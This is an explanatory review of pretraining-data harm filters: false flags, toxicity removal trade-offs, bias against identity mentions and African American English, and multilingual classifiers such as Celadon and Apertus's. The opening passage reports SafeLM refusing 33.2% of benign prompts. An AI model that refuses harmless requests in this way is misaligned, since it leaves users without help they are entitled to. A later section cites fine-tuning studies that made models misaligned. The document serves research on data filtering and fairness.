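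Rewriting a harmless page wastes compute and could teach the model bad habits. SafeLM's pretraining data included refusal dialogues made from the highest-scored pages, so a false flag could teach the model to refuse a harmless request. Minder and colleagues found that SafeLM refused 33.2% of benign prompts, compared with 13.6% to 17.2% for their own small models. When they applied their own post-training to SafeLM's base model, the rate fell to 17.3%. Most of the excess refusals therefore seem to come from SafeLM's post-training, and false flags in the pretraining data probably contributed little.

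Wrongly flagging text does the most damage when the developer trains the model against flagged text. Glarou and Jaggi removed the documents rated most medical, up to 20% of all tokens. Then, every 50 training steps, they adjusted the model to make text from the top 5% less probable. For the largest model, this raised the amount of fine-tuning needed to match the unfiltered model from 100,000 tokens to 2.09 million. The model would learn to predict any good text in the top 5% badly, which is worse than leaving that text out of training. Using a stricter cutoff for this step than for removal, as Glarou and Jaggi did, limits the risk. They note that they did not systematically vary the classifier's quality, so the size of the risk is unknown.

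### When removing toxic text backfires

Even a perfect scorer would not guarantee a better model, because some harmful text may be useful in training. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters. For some, they used Perspective to remove training documents that scored above a chosen toxicity threshold. The models with the strictest filters generated the least toxic text, but they were the worst at recognising toxicity, even after fine-tuning for that task. Most of their question-answering scores fell too.

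| Documents removed from C4 | Text kept | Change in average question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Toxicity below 0.06 | 92% | +1.7% |

Longpre and colleagues point out that the models may have done worse simply because they had less text. The last row suggests this isn't the whole explanation, since removing the least toxic 8% of the text improved the average. The model trained without that text also recognised toxicity best on every test set.

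These results do not isolate the effect of removing toxic text, because Perspective also labels some non-toxic text as toxic. The documents it scored as highly toxic were also 2.5 to 3.5 times as long as the others. Books stood out for both high toxicity and high quality, so some of the lost performance may come from removing good books.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, avoided this problem by adding text from a known toxic source. They kept the amount of C4 text fixed and added varying amounts of 4chan posts, from 0% to 25% of the training data. They then tried several ways of making the resulting 1-billion-parameter models less toxic. The table shows the average toxicity of the models' continuations of ToxiGen prompts, as scored by Perspective from 0 to 100.

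| Correction | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to avoid toxic content | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Steering shifts the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity. The model trained with 4chan text was more toxic at first but less toxic after every correction. Weak steering had only a small effect on its ability to predict ordinary text. Stronger steering cut its toxicity to 2.6 but harmed that ability much more.

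Li and colleagues think that exposure to toxic text gives a model a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which a correction can then target without disturbing much else. In support of this, simple classifiers that used the model's internal activity to detect toxicity were about one percentage point more accurate when the model was trained with 25% 4chan text than with none. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of toxicity from that of other differences between 4chan and C4, such as 4chan's conversational style. Training another model with the same amount of harmless forum text would help separate these effects.

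The result is also a weak justification for using an inaccurate filter. The benefit peaked at around 10% toxic text for most corrections, and the smallest amount tested was 5%. In the earlier example, a filter with 95% recall would leave about 0.27% toxic text, which may be too little to help with correction but enough to teach the model something harmful.

### Refusing questions about a removed subject

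Rathi and Radford's refusal experiment seems to point the other way. They trained their largest chat models to refuse consumer health questions while still answering ordinary requests. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests.

The other filtered models lacked this advantage. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions, so it had not learned to distinguish the two.

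The researchers think this happens because a model trained with token removal only has to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxic text lacks this cue because hostile sentences consist mostly of ordinary words. Consistent with this explanation, models trained on filtered tokens could still separate medical from non-medical text but were worse than unfiltered models at telling neurology from infectious disease. Such a model could refuse every medical question but would struggle to answer questions on one branch of medicine while refusing those on another.

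If this explanation is right, medical text that the filter misses would teach the model some medicine and also make its refusals less reliable. Document filtering leaves medical words scattered through the pages it keeps, which would make those words more familiar to the model and could explain the method's poor result. To test this, researchers could filter with deliberately corrupted labels and then train the same models to refuse.

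### From knowledge to dispositions

Rathi and Radford suggest that their results probably extend to filtering for misalignment, including text that affects a model's character. There is reason to doubt this, because a model can't easily learn a medical fact that is absent from its training data, but how it tends to act may depend on the balance of examples and on post-training. Training only on text that scored 0 for harm made SafeLM less safe, and Tice and colleagues found that the benefits of filtering out AI-related text shrank after post-training.

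Text that changes a model's disposition may also look harmless. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) fine-tuned models on two kinds of text containing false claims about the same seven facts, and only one kind made the models misaligned. Llama Guard and a GPT-4o judge flagged at most 2.25% of any of these datasets, although both flagged more than 75% of deliberately bad medical and financial advice. A simple word-count classifier distinguished the two kinds of false text with 89% accuracy. Improving a scorer's agreement with a harm rubric would not help separate them, because the rubric does not capture the difference that the classifier detected.

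Using a language model to filter post-training conversations has had similarly weak results. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), training GPT-4.1 on the unfiltered data raised its misalignment score in an automated audit by 0.13, and training on the filtered data raised it by 0.12. Adding predictions of how the data would change the model reduced the increase to 0.09. Training on a random half of the data raised the score by 0.21, so an experiment on labelling errors would also need to control for the amount of text.

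No published experiment appears to have added known errors to harm or value tags in a pretraining corpus and measured the effect on a model's dispositions. Minder and colleagues used harm labels that were mostly wrong, according to their audit, but they did not train a comparison model on cleaner ones. A direct test could start with carefully checked tags, then remove some correct tags for one model and add false tags for another. A third model could receive as many false tags as the second, but concentrated on a few kinds of page, as a real scorer's errors often are.

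The models would also have to be large enough to show an effect. Minder and colleagues' comments improved choices in dilemmas about AI risk by about 2 percentage points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, and by 18 points in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion. In a noise experiment at the smaller scale, errors could appear to make no difference simply because accurate labels had barely helped.

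## Identity mentions and dialect in English filters

A scorer can be accurate overall and still make many of its mistakes on text about one group of people, or in one group's dialect. If the developer removes flagged text, the model may be trained on little ordinary writing by or about that group. Researchers have measured this problem in English in two ways. Some count how often scorers flag sentences that mention an identity, such as "transgender" or "Muslim". Others compare results across dialects, usually African American English (also called African American Language) and the English associated with white Americans.

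### An audit of four filters and three guardrails

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran seven systems on sentences from 102,727 English pages in one Common Crawl snapshot. They found mentions of gender and origin by matching words against lists and looking up named people in Wikidata, a public database.

Two of the four filters were blocklists. The first, which the audit calls Shutterstock, consists mostly of sexual terms and was used to build C4. The second, Hatebase, contains mainly racist and misogynist terms. The other two were classifiers: the fastText toxicity filter from the Dolma corpus, and HateBERT, a language model trained further on posts from banned Reddit communities. The guardrail models were Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, which was released with the safety benchmark SALAD-Bench.

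MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed most, with a kappa of 0.604. Llama Guard's kappa was 0.340 with MD-Judge and 0.301 with Qwen3Guard. The Shutterstock blocklist agreed with both more than Llama Guard did, with kappas of 0.498 and 0.504 respectively. A list of sexual terms and a good classifier would both flag most pornography, so this agreement doesn't prove that the guardrails react to single words.

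Hatebase, Dolma and HateBERT agreed only weakly with every guardrail. For HateBERT, this was almost inevitable because it flagged less than 1% of the sentences about any group. Different definitions of harm also lowered agreement. In sentences that no filter had flagged, more than two-thirds of Llama Guard's flags were for intellectual property or privacy, which none of the filters covers.

The table shows the percentage of sentences mentioning each group that each system flagged.

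| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| Hatebase | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Dolma | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama Guard | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 |

Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all the filters and guardrails over-flag marginalised groups. Their figures for transgender people and women support this for Shutterstock and the three guardrails, but Hatebase flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones, and Dolma showed little difference.

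### What the percentages measure

These rates are far too high for ordinary web text. In an earlier benchmark on the same Common Crawl snapshot, *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) found that the Shutterstock list removed 2.3% of mentions of Western men. In the audit, the same list flagged 47.3% of the sentences mentioning men.

The explanation is that the audit's sample contained a disproportionate amount of flagged text, although it is unclear how much. According to the paper, the identity analysis used 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had flagged. In that case, the four filters' rates should add up to at least 100% for every group. For men they add up to only 76.9%, so some sentences must have passed all four filters, at least at the thresholds used for the table.

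Analyzing only flagged sentences can create a difference between groups where none exists. Suppose a blocklist flags 2% of web sentences about each of two groups. Other filters flag a further 2% of the sentences about the first group and 0.5% of those about the second, with no overlap. Among all flagged sentences, the blocklist flagged 50% of those about the first group and 80% of those about the second.

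Correct flags may also account for some of the difference. Words for transgender people are common on pornographic sites, and a filter meant to remove pornography should flag those pages. To measure bias, researchers would need to compare the flag rates for harmless sentences about each group.

### How many Central American sentences?

The audit's most extreme result was for sentences that mention Central America, a United Nations region that includes Mexico. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of them, compared with 26.2% for other regions. Qwen3Guard flagged 98.7% of the Central America sentences and Shutterstock 99.3%.

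The paper reports 9,975 sentences across all regions but gives no count for this region. The count must be at least 458, because no smaller total could produce the rounded percentages for all seven systems, so the result does not come from only a handful of examples.

Llama Guard's 95.9% flag rate for sentences mentioning Central Americans could still come from a handful of websites. If one adult site repeated nearly the same sentence on hundreds of pages, each system would give nearly all the copies the same label. This would fit the rates, since five of the seven systems flagged either fewer than 1% of the sentences or more than 95%. The paper doesn't report how many of the sentences are distinct, and its confidence intervals for these rates assume that the sentences are independent. Removing near-duplicates and counting the source websites would show whether a few sites produced the result.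 Until then, the 95.9% rate is weak evidence about how Llama Guard treats Central Americans in general.

### What two annotators would keep

Two linguistics students interning with the research team judged 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of the text that filters flagged and 91.3% of the text that guardrails flagged. One sentence they would have kept describes a drag queen character who resembles the activist Sylvia Rivera.

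Stranisci and colleagues oversampled sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the sample contained relatively little text that every system would flag. They also asked the students to weigh the harm of removing each text against the harm of keeping it, which is a different question from whether the text is toxic. For these reasons, the figures do not mean that the filters' precision on web text is about 11%.

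The students gave the same answer for 85% of sentences, with a kappa of 0.46. If they removed text equally often, each would have removed about 17% of the sample, and they would have agreed on removing about 9%. Removing only the sentences they agreed on would have kept about 91% of the sample, close to the share kept for flagged text. On these difficult sentences, a flag was apparently a poor guide to what people would remove.

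Some of the decisions also depended on values that other annotators might not share. The students marked 41 sentences for removal because they presented sex workers as commodities, and marked 22 to keep because removing them would make sex workers less visible. The paper's examples from both groups are advertisements. Stranisci and colleagues accept that two annotators cannot represent the range of opinion about harm.

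### How much ordinary text each filter removes

The benchmark by Stranisci and Hardmeier is a better guide to what a developer would lose. They applied seven filters to five samples of about 103,000 pages each. In each sample they counted about 128,000 mentions of people listed in Wikidata, grouped by gender and by whether the person was Western or "post-colonial", a category that includes African Americans. The table shows the percentage of mentions each filter removed.

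| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| profanity-check | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Dolma | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

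Most of the harm filters removed a larger share of the mentions of women than of other mentions, but the overall effect was small. Women made up 21.5% of all mentions before filtering and 21.2% after the Shutterstock blocklist. The last two filters score quality by comparing pages with a reference collection. One uses OpenWebText, which consists of pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. That filter raised women's share to 24.7% but removed a third of the mentions of women. A developer concerned with the total amount of text about women would therefore worry more about the OpenWebText filter than about the Shutterstock blocklist.

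The quality filters were also poor at removing harmful text, and both were more likely to keep sentences that the harm filters had flagged than other sentences. The Wikipedia filter kept 90.5% of flagged sentences and 85% of all sentences. The OpenWebText filter kept 69.3% of flagged sentences and 55% of all sentences.

To explain the gender gap, Stranisci and Hardmeier looked up the occupations of the people whose mentions the harm filters removed. "Pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions were removed, but was not among the top five for Western women in the full sample. The most common occupations among the Western men whose mentions were removed were much the same as in the full sample. At least part of the gap seems to come from pages about pornography, which many developers would want to remove.

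Other removals are plain mistakes. Two of Hatebase's five most frequent matches were "married to" and "of white". "Married to" is common in biographies, which may help explain why Hatebase flagged 15.1% of the audit's Western European mentions, twice its usual rate.

Few outsiders can repeat this kind of test on a commercial model's corpus. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that the reports for ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, did not mention filtering harmful pretraining text.

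### African American English in web corpora

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version built without its blocklist. The blocklist had removed 42% of the documents classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classified as White-aligned English.

In a sample of the documents the list excluded, only 31% belonged to largely sexual topics, while others concerned medicine, science or law. The list excluded 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, because it caught long documents more often.

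The 42% figure needs some caution because a model assigned the dialects based on the words in each document. One spelling of a racial slur is both on the blocklist and typical of African American English online. A document containing it is more likely to be labeled African American English and is certain to be removed, so the dialect label and the removal are not independent.

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) provide a partial check in *Data Caricatures*. They used a separate model to detect grammatical features, such as leaving out "is" in "he running". The blocklist reduced the frequency of all 17 features they examined, even though blocklists match words, not grammar. Their document counts, which rely on the same word-based dialect model, imply a loss of 37%.

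They also measured the dialect's share of documents in 12 pretraining corpora. It was about 0.03% in FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, roughly a thirtyfold drop. Some of that drop is expected, because FineWeb-Edu's filter selects pages for teaching and few textbooks or lessons use the dialect.

### Sixteen filters on the same text

Deas and colleagues then ran 16 filters on documents from RedPajama-v2, a large collection of lightly filtered web pages. They used equal numbers of African American English and White-aligned English documents, each of which the dialect model had rated at least 80% likely to be in that dialect. Thirteen filters gave the African American English documents lower average scores, making them more likely to be removed. These included toxicity classifiers and language detectors, which are only supposed to identify English.

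Three filters favoured African American English. Two of them used Wikipedia as a model of good text, although Wikipedia is mostly in standard English.

A possible reason is that many of the documents were not in the dialect. Three native speakers of African American English read a sample of documents from C4. They found features of the dialect in only 31% of those that the model had rated 80% to 90% likely to be in it, and in 23% of those it had rated higher. Many of the documents without these features were lists of search terms or of musicians such as Lil Wayne. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, the test partly measured how filters treat pages about hip hop, and a page about a musician could easily resemble Wikipedia.

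The experiment also compared average scores, so it doesn't show how much text each filter would remove at the threshold a developer would use.

A second test used sources more certain to contain the dialect. Eleven of the 16 filters scored interview transcripts above both tweets and song lyrics, and 12 scored tweets above lyrics. This suggests that both the form of the writing and the dialect affected the scores, but the test cannot separate the two effects because it had no matching transcripts and lyrics in White-aligned English.

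The text that remains after filtering doesn't necessarily represent the dialect's speakers well. Annotators thought that 51% of the C4 texts in which they found features of African American English were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some were marketing posts in which companies imitated the dialect. The annotators also judged that 24.5% of the dialect text left in C4 reinforced stereotypes and that 28.9% would be inappropriate for a language model to generate.

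The stereotype figure is very uncertain. The three annotators agreed no more than expected by chance (kappa = −0.021), and each pair shared about 14 texts on average. Deas and colleagues deliberately left "stereotype" largely undefined to capture personal reactions, so the figure reflects the three annotators' own reactions.

### Where the errors come from

Annotators often mistake an unfamiliar dialect for rudeness. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) give the example "I saw his ass yesterday", which can mean "I saw him yesterday" in African American English. Perspective gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%.

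The same pattern appears in two collections of tweets widely used to train classifiers. A classifier trained on one of them wrongly labelled 46.3% of inoffensive African American English tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of inoffensive White-aligned tweets. Comparing accuracy by dialect would have hidden this problem. The classifier was more accurate overall on African American English tweets (94.3%) than on White-aligned ones (87.5%), probably because annotators had labelled most of the African American English tweets offensive.

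Identity words cause errors even in standard English. Much online abuse targets minorities, so the names of these groups appear unusually often in the toxic examples that classifiers learn from. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, an earlier classifier from Unitary, the maker of Detoxify. A sentence about a Christian man pointing a gun at a woman scored 0.68 for toxicity, which rose to 0.90 when "Muslim" replaced "Christian".

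Ghimire also gave toxic-bert 10,000 tweets in each dialect. The average score was 0.28 for African American English and 0.15 for standard English, and the gap persisted at nearly every threshold. Ghimire treated every tweet as harmless, though some may not have been. Korbak and colleagues used Detoxify's later "unbiased" version in their 2023 experiment, and Ghimire did not test whether it has the same gap.

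The SafeLM classifier may also have learned to treat mentions of minorities as a sign of harm, because a third of the mostly toxic examples added to its training data were statements about them. Maini and colleagues did not report error rates by group.

Reclaimed slurs also cause errors. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, discuss a test of four hate-speech classifiers on sentences such as "We fought hard for queer rights." The classifiers correctly judged only about 18% to 40% of the harmless reclaimed uses but handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, probably because training data contains plenty of friendly swearing and few reclaimed slurs.

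Unusual spelling alone does not seem to explain the dialect gap. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested filters for image-generation prompts on five English dialects and on text with a similar amount of misspelling. The dialects caused errors that the misspellings did not. The gaps varied by filter and dialect, and were close to zero for Indian English.

Biased labels can also damage the models trained with them. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four ways to make GPT-2 less toxic, all of which relied on labelled comments from Jigsaw. One method raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, by a factor of 2.1 on harmless White-aligned tweets and 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities.

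Xu and colleagues tested another method, whose strength can be adjusted. Without it, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on the same tweets in White-aligned English. At the strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high. They corrected a model that was already trained, so the size of the effect may not carry over to filtering a pretraining corpus, but the labels would favour the same kinds of text.

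### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to tell annotators which dialect they are reading. Sap and colleagues tried this with 1,351 tweets. On a scale from 0 (not offensive to anyone) to 1 (offensive to someone), the average rating of African American English tweets fell from 0.55 to 0.44. The dialect label did not significantly change how offensive annotators personally found the tweets, though asking them to consider the author's likely race did.

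The experiment doesn't show that the lower ratings were more accurate. Three-quarters of the annotators who reported their race were white, and some may have given lower ratings to avoid appearing prejudiced. A developer could easily add a similar note to an annotator model's rubric, but would need to check that the model didn't start giving low ratings to real abuse in the dialect.

The method also needs a reliable dialect label. If the word-based model is wrong about most web pages it labels as African American English, the note will often be wrong too. Hiring annotators who speak the dialect avoids this problem but costs more. Deas and colleagues paid theirs $22.50 an hour. Annotators with the same background can still disagree, as those annotators did about stereotypes.

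Rebalancing means adding harmless examples about a group, or in its dialect, to the classifier's training data, which weakens the link between identity words and harm. Harmless text that mentions a group is easy to find in encyclopedias and news reports. Authentic African American English is much scarcer, and a developer who simply collected web pages would get many song lyrics, keyword lists and imitations.

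There is some evidence from emotion detection, a related task, that training on a dialect helps. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found that dialect-aware fine-tuning made a model fairer on African American English without causing major errors on other text. But the model still wrongly detected joy about 1.5 times as often in text with few features of the dialect.

Group-specific thresholds require no retraining. Suppose a corpus has 100,000 documents in a dialect, 1% of them harmful. The usual threshold catches 90% of the harmful documents but wrongly flags 20% of the harmless ones. A higher threshold for this dialect catches 60% of the harmful documents and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

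| Threshold | Harmless documents removed | Harmful documents kept |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 19,800 | 100 |
| Higher | 4,950 | 400 |

The higher threshold saves 14,850 harmless documents and lets through 300 more harmful ones. This may well be worthwhile for a scarce dialect. But the extra harmful text could include abuse aimed at the dialect's speakers, and Sabadin and colleagues warn that making a system less sensitive to a dialect also reduces protection for the people who speak it. The method also depends on accurate dialect labels. If only 30% of the documents with the label are really in the dialect, the other 70% would get the higher threshold by mistake.

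Dodge and colleagues recommend not using blocklists. In C4, this would restore about 30 million documents, of which roughly 21 million are not largely sexual. A developer would then need another way to find the remaining 9 million. A developer could still use a blocklist to select documents for a classifier to check. A classifier as fast as FineWeb-Edu's would take about 17 GPU-hours to check the 42 billion tokens that C4's list excluded. It would still need testing on harmless text about each identity group, because it could reject much of the same text as the list.

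## Harm labels across languages and cultures

The makers of a multilingual filter may not speak every language it scores, a problem they don't face when a filter misjudges African American English. Such a filter can fail in three ways: the scorer may handle a language poorly, the same score may mean different things in two languages, or the rubric may reflect one culture's idea of harm. These failures need different remedies, since a scorer that handles Polish well can still apply an American rubric to Polish text. Two open projects, Common Corpus and Apertus, have published enough detail to check for all three.

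### Common Corpus and its five dimensions

Common Corpus is a large collection of copyright-free text, much of it from 18th- and 19th-century books and newspapers. For *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett and colleagues took two million passages from it in nine languages. The sample included 500,000 passages each in English and French, and 100,000 each in Polish, Portuguese, Dutch and Latin.

The rubric has five dimensions: race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, disability, and violence. On each, a passage scores 0 if it mentions a stereotype or violent act objectively, 1 if it implies a bias, 2 if it states one clearly, and 3 if it promotes hatred or calls for violence. Annotators had to disregard slurs and vulgar words, so that prejudice would count even when worded politely, but swearing alone would not.

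To choose an annotator model, the researchers scored about 15 passages by hand and compared three models' scores with their own. Claude 3 Haiku often refused the task or gave too many 3s, and GPT-3.5 scored too low. Llama 3.1 came closest, so they used it to label the two million passages. But the hand-scored passages all came from US newspapers, so the match is weak evidence of how well Llama scores Polish or Latin. The hand labels also contain mistakes, including three whose justifications cite an outdated word for Chinese people that the passage doesn't contain.

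The researchers then trained Celadon, a distilled classifier that scores 100,000 passages in 5 minutes, while Llama takes 205 minutes. *Common Corpus* (2025) reports that the project used Celadon to filter harmful content before releasing the corpus.

The 2024 paper reports Celadon's accuracy by dimension but not by language. In the table below, average recall weights the four scores equally. The last two columns count any score above 0 as a flag and are calculated from the published counts for about 133,000 test passages.

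| Dimension | Accuracy | Average recall | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and origin | 95.1% | 73.4% | 74% | 77% |
| Gender and sexuality | 95.5% | 71.4% | 70% | 75% |
| Religion | 93.1% | 72.9% | 71% | 84% |
| Disability | 98.5% | 69.7% | 65% | 62% |
| Violence | 79.9% | 74.5% | 77% | 90% |

Arnett and colleagues warn that the accuracy column is misleading. On disability, a classifier that always answered 0 would be right 98.0% of the time. Precision would be lower on the full corpus than in the table, because the researchers discarded harmless passages until only about half of the data was harmless. Llama produced the reference labels, so the table shows only how well Celadon agrees with Llama.

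An average can also hide lower accuracy in some languages. Accuracy of 80% on violence could mean 90% on English and French, which make up half of the labelled passages, and 70% on the other languages. One reason to suspect such a gap is that Celadon adapts DeBERTa-v3-small, which Microsoft trained on English text, so Celadon had to learn the other eight languages mostly from the labelled passages.

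The project added up each passage's five scores to decide how to treat it. Passages with a total of 7 or more were labeled toxic and sent for rewriting. Those with a total of 4 to 6, or a score of 3 on any one dimension, got a content warning. Suppose a pamphlet calls for the murder of everyone of one race and scores 3 for race, 3 for violence and 0 for the rest. It would get only a warning, because its total is 6. Each score is at most 3, so a passage must score on at least three dimensions to reach 7. Arnett and colleagues deliberately set a high threshold because both Llama and Celadon might be oversensitive and public-domain text is scarce.

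### Archaic language and bad scans

Arnett and colleagues built their own classifier because an existing one, trained on web text, did badly on old documents. The existing classifier gave a toxicity score of 0.99 to Bible verses about which foods to eat and 0.97 to a French record of the inscriptions on church bells. The French text was full of capital letters and accents garbled by optical character recognition, the software that turns scanned pages into text. The team ran a correction program first, but many errors remained. Scanning errors can also hide harm, since a classifier may miss a slur with two wrong letters.

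Every model tested had trouble scoring violence. In Celadon's training data, 36% of passages scored above 0 for violence, compared with 2% to 12% for each of the other dimensions. The rubric gives an objective account of violence a 0, but Llama tended to give any description of it a higher score, and old newspapers contain many reports of murders and wars.

Rewriting a historical source can damage it more than scoring it wrongly. In one sample passage, the writer attacks white Southerners who refused manual labour and left it to Black workers. The model's "detoxified" version changed the two groups to "wealthy landowners" and "laborers", which removed the racial injustice the writer was complaining about.

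### Nine classifiers for Apertus

Apertus is a family of open language models from the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). The technical report, *Apertus* (2025), describes pretraining on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. Nine of these languages had a toxicity classifier: English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese. Each classifier is a small network on top of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual embedding model.

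The Apertus team took its training labels mainly from Arnett and colleagues but used a different threshold for toxicity. Because toxic examples were scarce, the team counted any passage with a total score above 0 as toxic. A newspaper report that scores 1 for violence is therefore a toxic example for Apertus but harmless for Arnett and colleagues. In Celadon's training set, about 72% of the passages with any toxicity had a violence score above 0. The Apertus classifiers probably learned largely to recognise violence in old books and newspapers, and the team then ran them on modern web pages. Arnett and colleagues had built Celadon because classifiers transfer badly between those two kinds of text.

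The labels the Apertus team used for other languages do not cover Chinese, so the team instead used a set of Chinese comments labelled for toxicity about sexuality. The Chinese classifier may well miss racial and religious abuse as a result.

Fan's model card, *Multilingual Toxicity Classifiers used in Apertus Pretraining*, lists accuracy by language. Eight of the nine classifiers scored between 79.6% and 82.6%, and the Portuguese one scored 94.6%. The card doesn't explain the difference. The Portuguese examples may have been easier, for instance if most of the toxic passages came from one publication. Half of the examples in each test were toxic, Llama had again produced most of the labels, and the team had used the same examples to choose the best version of each classifier.

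The team removed the 5% of web documents in each language with the highest scores. If 4% of documents are harmful, and the scores of harmful and harmless documents follow bell curves with the same spread, a filter with 80% accuracy would catch about 44% of the harmful documents at that cutoff. About 65% of the documents it removed would be harmless.

The team exempted the English dataset FineWeb-Edu from the toxicity filter, reasoning that selecting for educational content had already filtered it. It was the only general English web text in the first 5 trillion tokens of training, so the English toxicity classifier had no effect on that stage.

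Most languages had no harm filter at all.

| Languages | Quality filter | Toxicity filter |
|---|---|---|
| The nine listed above | Yes | Top 5% removed, with exemptions |
| 12 others with plenty of web text | Yes | No |
| About 1,790 others | No | No |

According to the report, the team did not filter the smallest languages because their web text runs out quickly. It took a smaller sample of them only to keep languages in proportion after filtering the large ones. A newer version, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), extends the quality filter from 20 languages to 100 but keeps the old toxicity filters, so quality scoring has spread across languages much faster than harm scoring.

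The project took more care with its fine-tuning data. According to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026), volunteers labelled a sample of the instruction data, and the team used their labels to compare several classifiers. It chose one based on Qwen3-32B and used it to label the whole set. This labelling was part of post-training and did not affect which web pages the base model was trained on.

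### Reading the language

A multilingual model can perform very differently across languages. TextDetox's *Multilingual Toxicity Classifier for 15 Languages* (2025) has an F1 of 0.97 in Hindi, 0.92 in English, 0.73 in German, 0.59 in Italian and 0.56 in Amharic. A shortage of text might explain the low score in Amharic, but is unlikely to explain the one in Italian. Each language has its own test data, and the Italian examples may be harder or less consistently labeled. The model also has difficulty with mixed language. It scores 0.61 on Hinglish, a blend of Hindi and English, although it does well in each language separately.

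The best evidence that small scorers can work across languages comes from *Judging Quality Across Languages* (JQL, 2025), which measures educational quality, not harm. The project collected human scores for a set of documents and machine-translated the documents. It used the human scores to pick the best annotator models, then trained small scorers on those models' labels for text in 35 European languages. On translated test documents in Arabic, Thai and Chinese, which were absent from the training data, the small scorers matched the human scores about as well as they did in the European languages.

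Harm labels are likely to transfer between languages less well than labels for educational value. An explanation of photosynthesis is educational in any language, but an insult may depend on slang, a pun or the name of a local politician. Translated test documents can't show whether a scorer recognizes such insults, because they cover only the subjects of the original documents.

A scorer made for one language can be better even for judging quality. In *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2025) labelled 50 Romanian web pages by hand, added 50 translated English ones, and used them to choose an annotator model. Google's Gemma 3 12B did very well for its size when they wrote the prompt in Romanian and asked for step-by-step reasoning. The model labelled a million pages, and they trained a classifier on those labels.

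They then continued training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the pages their Romanian classifier preferred and, separately, on a similar amount of text chosen by JQL. Both filters beat unfiltered text, and the Romanian one did best on all three benchmarks. The result favours local scorers, but the two filters also used different annotator models, so the choice of language may not account for the whole gain.

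### One threshold, two languages

A scorer can rank pages equally well in two languages and still give higher scores in one of them. For example, it may rank Polish pages correctly against each other, and Spanish pages too, but score each Polish page a little higher than a comparable Spanish one. A single threshold then has very different effects in the two languages.

Suppose the scores in each language follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the average is 0 in language A and 0.8 in language B. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then for a threshold t and an average m,

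share removed = 1 − Φ(t − m)

A developer who wants to remove the top 5% of language A sets t at 1.645.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0 | 0.8 |
| Share removed | 5% | 20% |
| Removed from a million documents | 50,000 | 199,000 |

If 2% of the documents in each language are harmful, at least 179,000 of the documents removed from language B are harmless. If the average shifted in the other direction, to −0.8, the same threshold would remove only 0.7% of the documents and leave most of the harmful ones in.

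Cutting each language at its own percentile, as Apertus does, avoids this problem. JQL also found percentile cutoffs better suited to filtering than fixed thresholds. But using the same percentile for every language is only accurate if they all have the same share of harmful text. Suppose 2% of documents in language A and 8% in language B are harmful. Even with a perfect ranking, removing the 5% ranked most harmful in each would delete harmless documents equal to 3% of language A and leave 3 of every 8 harmful documents in language B.

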